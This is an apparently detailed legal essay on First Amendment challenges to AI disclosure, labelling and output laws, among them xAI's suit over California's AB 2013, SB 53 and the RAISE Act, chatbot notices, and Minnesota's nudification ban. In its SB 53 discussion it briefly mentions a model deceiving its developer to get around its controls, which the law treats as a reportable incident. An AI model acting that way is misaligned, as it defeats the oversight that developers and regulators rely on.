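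xAI replied that California's real aim was to influence what its models say by exposing data the state considers biased. Bernal noted that the language xAI quoted about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator. The legislative record helps California less than this suggests. A brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the appeal, quotes a state Senate analysis which says that transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases". Bernal's better point was that the statute does not require developers to report on bias at all.

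The judge then had to choose between *Zauderer* review and intermediate scrutiny. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising, and he thought AB 2013 was even further from that context than earlier cases were. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*. That choice is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's decision in the Berkeley phone case, which applied *Zauderer* to a law that was not meant to prevent deception.

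Oddly, Bernal described xAI as the party that wanted *Zauderer*, the most lenient test. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which xAI filed three weeks later to support the drug makers in *Stolfi*, suggests an explanation. xAI argues there that *Central Hudson* covers only restrictions on commercial speech. On that view, a compelled disclosure that doesn't meet *Zauderer*'s conditions faces strict scrutiny.

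Applying intermediate scrutiny, Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. However, he thought later evidence might show that the summaries have little value or that the law requires too much. He also repeated that consumer curiosity alone generally does not justify a disclosure law.

Bernal concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction. The title of The Volokh Conspiracy's post therefore goes slightly too far, because he did not hold that California would probably win.

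Bernal counted gaps in the evidence about the summaries' usefulness against xAI, but they should arguably have counted against California. The Supreme Court said in 2006 that the burden of proof at the injunction stage follows the burden at trial, and the state must justify its law under intermediate scrutiny.

xAI's pleading also hurt its other claims. It conceded that AI companies' datasets overlap and never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about its "generalizations and hypotheticals". The weakness matters for the speech claim too, because losing a valuable secret would be the most serious burden that AB 2013 could impose.

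### What the two sides argue on appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Its opponents at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describe its main arguments in their own brief. One is that the summaries are not commercial speech, because they do not propose a sale and xAI has no economic reason to publish them.

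xAI developed this argument in its Supreme Court brief. It called its training process its "secret sauce" and said that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit. If any information that might interest a buyer is commercial speech, a state could make Hermès explain how it chooses who may buy a Birkin bag, or make a carmaker say whether it thinks a rival's car is better. xAI also calls the reasoning circular. The information's usefulness to consumers makes the speech commercial, which lowers the level of scrutiny, and the same usefulness then supplies the state's interest.

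The circularity objection is xAI's strongest, and Justice Kavanaugh raised a similar concern in the meat labelling case. The carmaker example is weaker because the carmaker would be giving an opinion, and *X Corp. v. Bonta* already limits a state's power to demand one. A better example is xAI's question about how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work. The answer is a fact about the company that some clients might care about, but it has little to do with the service they are buying. The Ninth Circuit has not clearly explained why a state could not require the bank to disclose it.

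California argued in July that AB 2013 gives consumers facts that help them choose a model. "That is classic commercial speech," it wrote, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). This overstates the point, since the classic example of commercial speech is an advertisement, but the state does not need to show that the disclosures are a classic case if *Stolfi* remains good law. California also claims "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

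Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. The group says that tobacco companies did not want to disclose health risks either, and that laws compel disclosures because sellers would rather stay silent. It adds that xAI compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets at the February hearing.

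The comparison to food labels works fairly well, since a label lists ingredients without giving the recipe and AB 2013 accepts summaries and rough numbers. It works less well if the identity of a dataset is itself a secret, but xAI has not shown with specific facts that this is the case.

xAI also tries to distinguish *Stolfi* on the ground that Oregon's drug makers reported to an agency, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public. The nonprofit answers that Oregon's agency publishes what it receives. But the agency makes an exception for confidential trade secrets, and none of AB 2013's exemptions protects them. The Ninth Circuit could treat that as a meaningful difference.

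### Reasons for cleaning data

xAI's comparison with *X Corp.* focuses on the two topics that concern purpose, namely how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned or modified them. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished a platform's existing policies, which may be commercial speech, from its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that nobody disputes why developers clean data.

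That is true when a developer removes duplicate pages. But a developer might also remove text that it considers hateful or propagandistic, and explaining that choice could require taking a position on a political question. If this worries the judges, they could block the two topics and leave the other 10 in force, much as the panel in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* separated a company's own emissions from those of its suppliers and customers.

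Requiring developers to report bias raises a similar problem, because "bias" can mean a technical flaw or a political leaning. The nonprofit says bias is a technical matter, and gives the example of a traffic model that predicts weekends badly because it learned only from weekday commutes. That flaw can be identified without a political judgment. A requirement to report whether a chatbot leans left or right would be much harder to defend. AB 2013 is safer because it does not require developers to identify either kind of bias.

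### Curiosity, privacy and child safety

According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI argues that California is only satisfying consumers' curiosity. The nonprofit responds that AB 2013 also serves privacy, child safety and public health.

The privacy interest fits the law best, because developers must say whether their data includes personal information. The child safety interest fits less well. Researchers have found child sexual abuse images in several prominent training datasets, so parents could benefit from knowing which datasets a developer used, but only if the developer's summary is specific enough to identify them. The public health argument is weaker still. The group suggests that people should know whether a developer used data linked to "AI psychosis", but none of the 12 topics covers that.

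The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports California. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its argument that transparency laws help people make decisions "as both consumers and citizens" and deserve a relaxed test when they promote accurate information about commercial products. Including citizens broadens the public interest in disclosure, but it could also weaken the case for calling the speech commercial, since someone may want the information to vote or campaign rather than to choose a chatbot.

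The Knight First Amendment Institute took no position on trade secrets. According to its *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, it asked the court to affirm only "with respect to xAI's First Amendment claim".

Both groups think the burden on xAI is small. CAIDP, an advocacy group that backs the law, reports in its guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted disclosures. This is some evidence that a developer can comply without being ruined, although those companies may have less to hide than xAI or may have disclosed less than California will eventually require.

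### Two courts that could change the result

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's ruling at oral argument on 18 November 2026. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reported.

Nine days before the argument, *Sanchez* strengthened California's position by treating a company's reports on its own emissions as commercial speech. A developer describing its training data is also reporting on its own operations. The court could follow *Sanchez* and *Stolfi* by applying intermediate scrutiny without deciding how far *Zauderer* extends. It could also affirm simply because Bernal was entitled to refuse an injunction on the evidence he had, but that ruling would give other states little guidance.

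The Supreme Court may address this issue in *Stolfi*. The drug makers have petitioned it to decide whether a reporting requirement gets intermediate scrutiny, and passes it, whenever it aims to correct product-specific "information asymmetries" (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*, 2026). In June the justices asked for the federal government's views on whether to take the case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026). If they eventually reject the Ninth Circuit's definition of commercial speech, Bernal's ruling will lose its main legal basis.

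### Safety disclosures under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

AB 2013 mostly concerns what a developer has already done, while California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) also covers what the developer's models might do. SB 53 applies to frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, and most of its duties fall on the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, tie disclosures to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

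Neither safety law was at issue in *xAI* or *Sanchez*, so any comparison with those cases is an inference. The laws contain several different duties, and a court could uphold some while blocking others.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If a company already has such a policy, publishing it resembles reporting Scope 1 emissions, because both state facts about what the company does. It also resembles disclosing the existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* said may be commercial speech. xAI has published its own framework, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites two pages of it as the company's AB 2013 disclosure.

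This duty is more vulnerable when a developer has no policy on a subject the state requires its framework to cover, such as when a model's abilities become dangerous. The developer would have to form a view, much as social media companies would have had to address California's categories of harmful posts. California could answer that deciding when a model gives too much help with a biological weapon is a question of product safety, while defining hate speech is an editorial choice. That is a good answer, but some thresholds will depend on how much risk the company thinks society should accept.

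Incident reports look easier to defend. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, while New York allows 72 hours. If someone steals a model's weights and people are injured as a result, the developer reports a past event involving its own product, which is close to a Scope 1 report. But SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception may be a fact, but the developer has to judge the risk to know whether it must report.

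California keeps the incident reports out of its public records, so they cannot help anyone choose a chatbot, and the consumer information reasoning in *Stolfi* and *xAI* does not fit them well. In a First Amendment defence, the state would have to rely on its own need to respond to danger. But confidentiality may also help the state. Bernal started from strict scrutiny because AB 2013 makes developers speak directly to the public, and a filing with an agency may not face the same presumption.

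xAI's attempt to distinguish *Stolfi* could therefore help California in a later case. If the Ninth Circuit agrees that telling an agency is less of an intrusion than telling the public, xAI might defeat AB 2013 and make SB 53's filings easier to defend. Confidentiality is not enough by itself, however. The child safety assessments in *NetChoice v. Bonta* were confidential too, and that did not save them.

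The duty to disclose assessments of catastrophic risk is the most open to challenge. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment when they release a new frontier model, and to send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

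These summaries resemble the climate risk reports that failed in *Sanchez*, because both require predictions about a politically disputed subject. They also partly resemble the assessments in *NetChoice*. But California can reasonably distinguish them. The climate reports covered a company's own prospects and strategy, while SB 53 concerns injuries that a developer's product might help cause. The developer also uses the methods in its own framework, so the state does not prescribe the conclusion.

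Parts of a risk assessment are factual. A developer reports a test result when it states how often its model gave correct instructions for a step in making a toxin, but it makes a prediction when it states how likely those answers are to contribute to mass deaths. A court could treat the two statements differently, even in the same summary.

The requirement to disclose risk predictions might survive strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest. The dispute would be about narrower alternatives. A challenger could argue that California should collect the test results and have its own experts judge the danger. California could respond that outsiders know too little about a new model to do this well, but it would need evidence for that claim.

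A challenge to the RAISE Act would probably begin in the Second Circuit, where *Sanchez* is not binding. That court has applied *Zauderer* to disclosures that aren't meant to prevent deception since at least 2001, when it upheld a law requiring labels on products containing mercury. New York may therefore have an easier time than California defending the factual parts of its law, but it would still have to explain why a prediction about catastrophe counts as factual.

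## Labels and warnings that users see

A label appears on the screen while someone is using the product, so it is harder to miss than a training data summary on a developer's web page, which few customers open. States have required labels that identify a chatbot as a machine, mark pictures as AI-made, explain how a shop set a price, or warn that a service can damage mental health. Judges have ruled on labels for election videos, online prices and social media, and those rulings are the best guide to how courts would treat a label on a chatbot.

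### Notices that the user is talking to an AI

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which give humanlike replies and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is not. The duties are heavier when the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must then disclose that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours of a continuing conversation it must repeat this and remind the minor to take a break. Operators must also state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. (The law's suicide protocol is a rule about the output itself, not a label.)

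New York's law on AI companions took effect two months earlier and applies whether or not anyone is misled. The operator must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, and must repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The opening notice is required at most once a day.

In Utah, the operator of a mental health chatbot must disclose that the chatbot is AI before a user's first use, when the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Most other businesses that use chatbots with customers must disclose this only if a customer clearly asks.

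NetChoice has not sued over any of these notices. Its announcement of another case, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), links to more than two dozen of its lawsuits against state and local laws, and none concerns a chatbot notice. Predictions about how courts would rule on the notices are therefore based mostly on cases about other labels.

California's basic notice looks the safest. It applies only where people are likely to be misled, which is the problem *Zauderer* addressed, and it states a plain fact about the operator's own product. New York's notice also goes to people who already know they are talking to software. Under *NIFLA* a state needs more than a hypothetical problem, but New York could cite chatbots such as Emilie, the Character.AI "psychiatrist" that gave a Pennsylvania investigator a false licence number. That evidence supports a notice at the start of a conversation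 better than one every three hours, since a user who has read the first notice already knows the chatbot is software. To defend the repetition, New York would have to argue, preferably with supporting research, that people forget this during a long and emotional exchange.

SB 243's reminder tells minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A court might treat these two messages differently, because *Zauderer* review covers only facts and the second message is advice. The statement that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is also a judgement, though a mild one. A judge who objected to the advice and the suitability statement could block them and leave the factual notice in force.

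### Marks on pictures, video and audio

California's SB 942 applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The law covers images, video and audio, but not text. Companies must offer users the option of a visible mark showing that AI made the content. They must also embed a hidden record in the file with the company's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and provide a free tool that reads these records.

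Another California law, AB 2839, made the person who shared the content responsible for labeling it. It restricted deceptive AI-made or edited material about candidates and elections in the months around a vote, and let people who received the material sue. Satire was lawful only with a label saying it had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as the largest other text.

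Christopher Kohls challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* after making a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, in which an AI imitation of her voice called her the ultimate diversity hire. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. He found that a label of the required size would fill the whole screen in Kohls's video and obscure the joke, so the rule would fail even a test more lenient than strict scrutiny. In August 2025 he struck the law down, holding that it was content-based and not narrowly tailored.

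The two California laws show why it matters whose speech carries the label. A chatbot company that identifies its product as software is describing what it supplies, and under *Zauderer* a seller has only a minimal interest in leaving out such a fact. Kohls, by contrast, was commenting on an election. Political satire has full protection, and a satirist has a strong interest in not explaining a joke, which often depends on the audience working it out. A state also cannot easily call the label a consumer disclosure when the viewer is not buying anything.

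SB 942 mostly avoids this problem by regulating the tool and letting the user decide whether to add a visible mark. If a cartoonist uses an image generator to draw the governor as a lobster, viewers see no label unless she adds one. The picture still contains a hidden record, so she could object that the state has attached information to her speech without her consent. She could cite the Supreme Court's 1995 decision striking down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, but the comparison is fairly weak because the record SB 942 requires identifies the system, not the person who used it.

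Her objection will get somewhat stronger in January 2027, when California is due to require large platforms to show users such records where they exist. The platform would then display the information beside the cartoon. That is much less intrusive than a caption inside it, but some viewers will trust or enjoy the picture less.

### How an algorithm set a price

Under New York law, a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set an individual price must display a fixed sentence near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." It must do this each time it shows such a price, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1,000.

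The National Retail Federation, a trade group for shops, argued that the sentence is misleading and sinister. Many of its members use purchase histories to offer discounts, and a shopper who reads the sentence may suspect that the price has gone up. In *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), Judge Jed Rakoff applied *Zauderer* and dismissed the suit. The sentence is true whenever the law requires it, because the law applies only if an algorithm has used personal data. Rakoff did not think some shoppers' dislike of the practice made the sentence controversial.

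His reasoning is close to the Ninth Circuit's in the Berkeley phone case. It also fits Sokhansanj and Arnold's suspicion that judges are less wary of notices that only explain how a product works. But the price notice had another advantage over most AI labels, because it accompanies an offer to sell a particular item at a particular price and so is clearly commercial.

Any appeal goes to the Second Circuit, whose 2001 decision on mercury labels favours New York. But the retailers' complaint about what the disclosure implies has some support, because the Ninth Circuit rejected the glyphosate warning for what it implied. New York replies that its law does not stop a shop from truthfully adding that the algorithm gave the customer 10 percent off.

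### Colorado's notice to young people

Health warnings have done worse. Colorado's House Bill 24-1136 requires social media platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state to give users under 18 information that helps them understand how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. Peer-reviewed articles or a collection of sources assembled under the law must support this information.

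A platform can design its own notice, guided by state standards, or it can use a pop-up. The pop-up appears once a minor has spent an hour on the platform that day or is using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and then reappears at least every 30 minutes. Fines run up to $20,000 per violation.

NetChoice sued, and Judge William Martínez blocked the requirement in November 2025, before it took effect. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Martínez, 2025) depends mainly on the finding that the notice is not commercial speech. Colorado had argued that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial, because users give their attention and data in exchange for the service. Martínez replied that the court must examine the compelled notice, not the platform's ordinary business. He found that the notice was not an advertisement, that it concerned social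 media in general rather than one product, and that the companies had no economic reason to provide it. In his view, it also made them give opinions on a matter of social, political and scientific concern.

The argument about economic motive is too broad, because no seller has an economic reason to publish a warning that drives customers away. Zauderer had no economic reason to mention litigation costs. Judge Bernal was more convincing in the xAI case, where he treated the same factors only as a guide. Martínez's point about generality is stronger, and a legislature can address it by requiring each company to describe its own service.

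Colorado relied on the Fifth Circuit's 2024 ruling in the Texas pornography case, which treated the websites' health warnings as commercial speech. Martínez distinguished that ruling because social media platforms curate individual feeds, which *Moody* treats as expression, and nothing in the Texas decision suggested that the pornographic sites did. Goldman (2025) welcomed the result in *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional*, but wrote of this distinction, "This can't be right." He has a point, since a website that chooses which videos to display is also selecting speech. The Texas precedent would have helped Colorado little anyway, because the Fifth Circuit still blocked the warnings, which made claims about addiction and brain development. It found them too contentious for *Zauderer* and thought they failed intermediate scrutiny as well.

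Martínez applied strict scrutiny because he had classed Colorado's notice as non-commercial speech. He accepted that the state has a compelling interest in informing young people about the risks of excessive use, but reasoned that it could have delivered the message itself or rewarded platforms that did so voluntarily. The state answered that a school lesson is no substitute for a notice at the moment of use. That is plausible, but Colorado offered no evidence for it, and Martínez doubted that a marginal gain would be enough. He never decided whether the notice was factual and uncontroversial, so the ruling does not settle whether a health warning would survive in a court that considered it commercial speech.

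On appeal, 43 states and the District of Columbia argued that the law would survive even strict scrutiny, according to *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law* (Curley, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups opposed the law, calling the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial", as MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026) reported. NetChoice compared the notice to a government warning on a book jacket or before a film, according to MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026).

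The Tenth Circuit will not resolve the dispute. Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from a legal group that had filed a brief supporting NetChoice. The injunction therefore stands, but it remains one trial judge's prediction of the outcome.

### The 2026 suits over social media warnings

NetChoice has since challenged three more warning laws. Minnesota's law applies to platforms with more than 10,000 monthly account holders in the state and covers users of every age. Platforms must show a warning about possible harm to mental health, with details of a crisis helpline, each time someone opens them. The warning stays until the user leaves or "acknowledges the potential for harm" and chooses to continue. Users cannot turn it off permanently.

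The state health department published four pages of sample warnings. Some are cautious, such as one that social media use "may negatively impact your mental health". One in MPR News's April 2026 report on the lawsuit warns that many images are edited and may affect self-esteem. Others criticise the platforms more directly. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes one: "The app shows what gets clicks, not what is true."

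That sentence would probably fail the factual test, because it implies that popular posts are false and that the platform does not care. The cautious samples are harder to attack. NetChoice cites the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which acknowledged gaps in the evidence and described most of the research as correlational. The word "may" allows for some of this uncertainty. But the advisory was about young people, and Minnesota would show the same warning to adults, whatever they were viewing.

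The law took effect on 1 July 2026. No court had blocked it, but the attorney general agreed not to enforce it immediately (MPR News, July 2026). In August the state asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech", according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026).

California's AB 56, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a single fixed warning. The warning, attributed to the Surgeon General, says that social media may benefit some young users but "is associated with significant mental health harms" and has not been proven safe for them. NetChoice has sued over the law (Bilyk, 2026, *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'*).

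The wording of AB 56 is more careful than Minnesota's. "Associated with" fairly describes correlational research, the text includes benefits, and the view it reports is attributed to a named official. That may not be enough in the Ninth Circuit, which judged the glyphosate warning by the impression it left even though the warning was literally true. California can reply that most regulators disagreed with the glyphosate warning, while concern about children and social media is much more widely shared.

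New York's S4505 is due to take effect on the same day. It requires platforms with potentially addictive features to show state-approved warnings, according to CNA's *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'* (2026). The warnings appear by default unless the platform reasonably determines that a user is over 17 (*Tech group challenges New York's social media warning law*, 2026), so adults whose age the platform has not established will see them too.

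NetChoice sued on 13 November, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that its complaint relies on the Colorado injunction. New York has a stronger position than Colorado had, because the Second Circuit already applies *Zauderer* to disclosures that are not meant to prevent deception. New York still has to persuade the judge that the warning is commercial speech, the point on which Colorado lost.

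### Size, frequency and placement

Size is the easiest burden to measure. AB 56's warning must cover at least a quarter of the screen for 10 seconds when a user first opens the platform each day, though the user can dismiss it. After three hours of use that day, and every hour after that, the warning must cover at least three quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, and the user cannot dismiss it. After the soda case, California will need evidence that a smaller notice would fail. The state can cite the Fifth Circuit's approval of warnings on half of each cigarette packet, but a packet is mainly a container, and AB 56's warnings cover the speech that the user came for.

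Repetition raises a different problem, because users learn nothing new from the tenth identical notice in a day. That notice is more likely meant to break a habit or make the service less pleasant to use. This may be good policy for a 13-year-old at midnight, but a state that defends repetition this way is trying to change behaviour. A judge may then ask for evidence that behaviour changes, as the D.C. Circuit did with the first picture warnings for cigarettes. A reminder every three hours is much easier to defend than one every 30 minutes, because few users will see it more than once a day.

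Placement matters because a notice can burden the reader as well as the company. Minnesota makes users acknowledge that a risk exists before they can read anything, which resembles the card that addressees had to return in *Lamont*. A banner that users can ignore does not make them respond before reading. On a chatbot, a banner above the conversation also leaves the reply intact, while a sentence inserted into the reply changes the output and could be mistaken for the developer's own advice.

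A company's freedom to respond to a required warning also affects the burden. Minnesota bars added text that "obscures the visibility or prominence" of the warning, and NetChoice says its members could not even explain that the message comes from the state. That may exaggerate the restriction, since a short attribution need not obscure the warning. In its amended complaint, NetChoice adds that Minnesota can change the required content without notice, according to MLex's *NetChoice files amended complaint challenging Minnesota's social media warning labels* (2026). A state could easily remove both objections by fixing the text in advance and starting it with the name of the agency that wrote it.

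### Three chatbot labels compared

Suppose a state requires every chatbot to display one sentence in small type above the text box at the start of each conversation. The table applies the elements of *Zauderer* review to three possible sentences. Their size, timing and placement are the same, so the differences in the results come from the wording.

| | "You are talking to an AI" | "This answer may be wrong" | "Chatbots can harm your mental health" |
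|---|---|---|---|
| About the company's own product | Yes | Yes, but it comments on the output | Only in part, because it covers all chatbots |
| Purely factual | Yes | Literally true, but may cast doubt on a correct answer | Doubtful, because it implies a risk of unknown size |
| Uncontroversial | Yes | Mostly | Probably not at present |
| Addresses a real problem | Yes, where users may be misled | Yes | Yes, but nobody knows how common it is |
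| Not unduly burdensome | Yes | Yes, unless it appears beside every answer | Uncertain, because it discourages use |

The first dispute over all three labels is whether they are commercial speech. A developer would cite Martínez and argue that none of them is an advertisement. A state would cite *Stolfi*, under which information can be commercial if it helps people decide about a transaction, and would point out that many users pay a monthly subscription. The state's argument is strongest for "You are talking to an AI", because whether a person is providing a service is one of the most basic facts a customer can know about it.

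That is also the best reason to uphold the first label, which would probably survive a court challenge. It resembles Ohio's requirement that Zauderer mention litigation costs, because leaving out the fact can mislead people about what they are being offered. The developer's strongest objection is that a notice in the middle of a role-play scene spoils the fiction for no benefit, since someone writing a detective story with a chatbot knows that the detective is not real. That objection is strong only against notices inside the conversation, because a line above the text box hardly disturbs the story.

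A state that required chatbots to display "This answer may be wrong" could point out that major developers already print similar cautions, so they can hardly call the statement false or the burden heavy. Opponents could answer that the state would be making a speaker disparage its own speech. People would be unlikely to accept a law requiring newspapers to print the same sentence under every article, although every article may be wrong. The label could also mislead a user into doubting a correct answer, such as the daily limit for ibuprofen, and trusting a worse source instead. A court would be more likely to uphold a general statement, such as "This system sometimes makes mistakes", which avoids most of these problems because it describes the product and not a particular answer.

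A state defending a required warning such as "Chatbots can harm your mental health" would first cite *NIFLA*, which left room for familiar health and safety warnings. It would add that a company has little legitimate interest in hiding a danger, and that "can" means only that harm sometimes happens. It could also cite lawsuits such as Megan Garcia's as examples of the danger, especially to children.

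The developer would reply that the lawsuits contain some families' allegations but don't establish how often chatbots cause harm or whether they help more people than they hurt. A reader is likely to take the sentence to mean that ordinary use is risky, and a court following the Ninth Circuit's approach to glyphosate would consider that impression. If chatbot output is protected speech, the label also resembles NetChoice's warning on a book jacket. The developer has the better argument on present evidence. A state would do better to require each company to disclose a specific finding about its own chatbot. For example, if a company's research had found that users who spent several hours a day with its chatbot reported feeling lonelier, the state could require the company to disclose that.

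## Rules on what the output may say

Safety rules change a chatbot's answer or stop the chatbot from giving it, whereas labels add words beside the answer. These rules range from bans on material that is already illegal to duties to be accurate or politically neutral, and they get harder to defend roughly in that order.

### Outputs that are already unlawful

Unprotected categories of speech, such as obscenity and defamation, cover AI output too. Lyons points out in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026) that a court hearing a defamation case would still have to decide who the speaker was and whether that person was at fault.

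Some sexual images of children are hard to place in these categories. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the government could not ban non-obscene sexual images of children who do not exist, because making them abuses no real child. Lyons thinks AI is a reason to reconsider that ruling. A sexual image with a real child's face added is different because it injures that child. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld a conviction for making such an image, but only after applying strict scrutiny.

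Fake sexual images of real adults are harder to classify. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, concludes that none of the established exceptions, including obscenity and fighting words, comfortably covers them. Laws against them may still be valid. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images without consent. The court found that the ban passed strict scrutiny, partly because it punished only intentional sharing and exempted speech such as journalism.

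### Help with a specific crime

A chatbot can also help someone commit a crime through output that is not itself illegal. The incitement exception rarely covers such help. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a filmed rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock is not advocating lawbreaking, and the user may not act on the explanation for months.

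*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is more useful to a state. James Perry bought *Hit Man*, a book of instructions for contract killing, and followed many of them when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting. The Fourth Circuit let the suit proceed, reasoning that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed help that a speaker gives for the purpose of assisting crime.

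For the purposes of its motion, the publisher, Paladin, made the unusual concession that it had intended criminals to use the book and had known that they would. The court warned that the First Amendment might bar liability where a speaker merely foresaw or knew that someone could misuse information. Most AI developers forbid criminal uses, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove the intent that Paladin conceded.

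A legislature could write a narrower rule that depends on what the user says. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence. A state could require a chatbot to stop helping once a user has described a plan to poison his wife. A novelist could still ask about poisons. The company's knowledge would be hard to prove, because nobody there reads the conversation as it happens, and it is unclear whether a court would treat what the model detects as something the company knows. A duty to take reasonable steps to detect such plans would avoid that question.

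### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota went well beyond *Casillas* in May 2026, when it passed House File 1606 (HF 1606), a ban on AI "nudification". The law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting people use it to nudify images. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers an image if it depicts an intimate part missing from the original picture of an identifiable person and a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual.

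The list of intimate parts comes from Minnesota's law on sexual crimes and includes the groin, buttocks, breast and inner thigh. A violation can cost up to $500,000, and victims can also sue. The company is liable even if it did not know about the image, the person in it consented, or nobody shared it. The ban does not cover images that a person needs substantial skill to create, for example with Photoshop.

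Before the vote, three women told a House committee that a man they trusted had made pornographic images of them from ordinary photographs, and one said he had done the same to more than 80 others. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for the bill, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits photographs, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Its main claim was overbreadth, a kind of facial challenge in which a company may object that a law punishes too much of other people's protected speech, even if the state could lawfully punish some of what happens on its own service. xAI's brief, quoted in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), complained that HF 1606 had no requirement of intent or sharing, no exception for consent or for images of artistic, political or medical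 value, and no protection for companies that police misuse.

Two examples show the problem. According to Gizmodo, xAI submitted an AI-generated picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, which xAI said the law might cover. The legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who dislikes both AI tools and Elon Musk, pointed out that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a photo of herself in a sundress and asked it to show her in a bikini.

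Minnesota's brief gave several answers:

- **Swimwear.** The state accepted that the ban can cover it. Someone photographed fully clothed, it argued, has a dignitary interest in not appearing in a Speedo. That is a fair point about other people's photographs, but it does not explain why Tewson may not edit her own.
- **Consent.** An adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one with a camera. This helps only if the state needs to leave people some other way to make the image. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why it did not simply exempt people who consent.
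- **Satire.** The state said the law exempts parody, because a covered image must be realistic. But a viewer can know that a governor never wrestled and still believe that the thighs in the picture are his.
- **Proportion.** xAI had said that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It gave no comparable figures for lawful images that the ban would stop.

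The last answer is the state's best, because a facial challenge depends on that comparison. But the state went too far when it cited *Casillas* to claim that the Constitution doesn't protect nonconsensual sexual images. The court there upheld a narrower law under the hardest constitutional test, which suggests how Minnesota could have written this one. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Minnesota had backed an early version of the bill but turned against the final one.

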